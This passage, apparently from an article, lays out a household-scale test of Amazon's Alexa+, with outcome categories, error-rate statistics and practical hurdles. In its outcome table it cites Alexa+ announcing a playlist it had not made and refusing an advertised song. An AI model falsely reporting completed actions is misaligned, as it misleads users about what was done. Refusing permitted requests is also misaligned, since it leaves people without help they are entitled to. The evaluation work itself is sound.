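The test would need many households, say 200, with different accents, levels of kitchen noise and devices, including some speakers without screens. Each household would try each task five times on different days. The repeats would show how consistent Alexa+ is, but the test would still need many households because one bad account record could ruin all five attempts in the same home.

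Testers would then judge each attempt by what actually happened, using the partner's records and not what Alexa+ said. They would sort the results into separate counts:

| Outcome | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | The partner's record matches the request | Consumer Reports' Italian dinner |
| Wrong action | Alexa+ did something the person didn't want | Tuohy's table on the wrong day |
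| False report | Alexa+ announced something it hadn't done | Pogue's "fresh playlist" |
| Refusal | Alexa+ said it couldn't help | Pogue's septic repair |
| Abandonment | The person gave up or finished without Alexa+ | Rogers at the touchscreen |

Some of these failures do much more harm than others. A refusal takes a few seconds and leaves the customer free to use a phone, while a wrong action can lose the customer a fare or a tank of fish. An assistant that fails 20% of the time by refusing may be better than one that fails 5% of the time by sending cars to the wrong address. Correct refusals should also be counted separately from mistaken ones, since Alexa+ was right to turn down Del Rey's sushi restaurant but wrong to turn down a song that Amazon advertises.

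If 200 households each tried a task once, the measured success rate would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if Alexa+ succeeded half the time, or 4 points if it succeeded 90% of the time. Measuring rare mistakes takes far more trials. If all 200 rides went to the right address, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. To show that it was below one in a thousand, testers would have to order about 3,000 rides without a mistake.

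The main practical obstacle to testing Alexa+ is that completed tasks create real rides and bookings. Five attempts in each of 200 households would mean 1,000 Uber rides that somebody would have to pay for or cancel. Restaurants would not welcome 1,000 bookings that nobody planned to keep. An independent group could stop each attempt at the final confirmation, which would catch wrong addresses but miss bookings that fail afterwards. Amazon and its partners could run the whole test on dummy accounts.

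The same households should also do the errands in the partners' apps, and give the everyday commands to the old Alexa where they can still get it. If people using Uber's app also picked the wrong address in 2% of orders, a 2% error rate for Alexa+ would be no worse than the app's. The organisers would have to finish within a few weeks, before Amazon changed the product again, and repeat the same tasks every few months.
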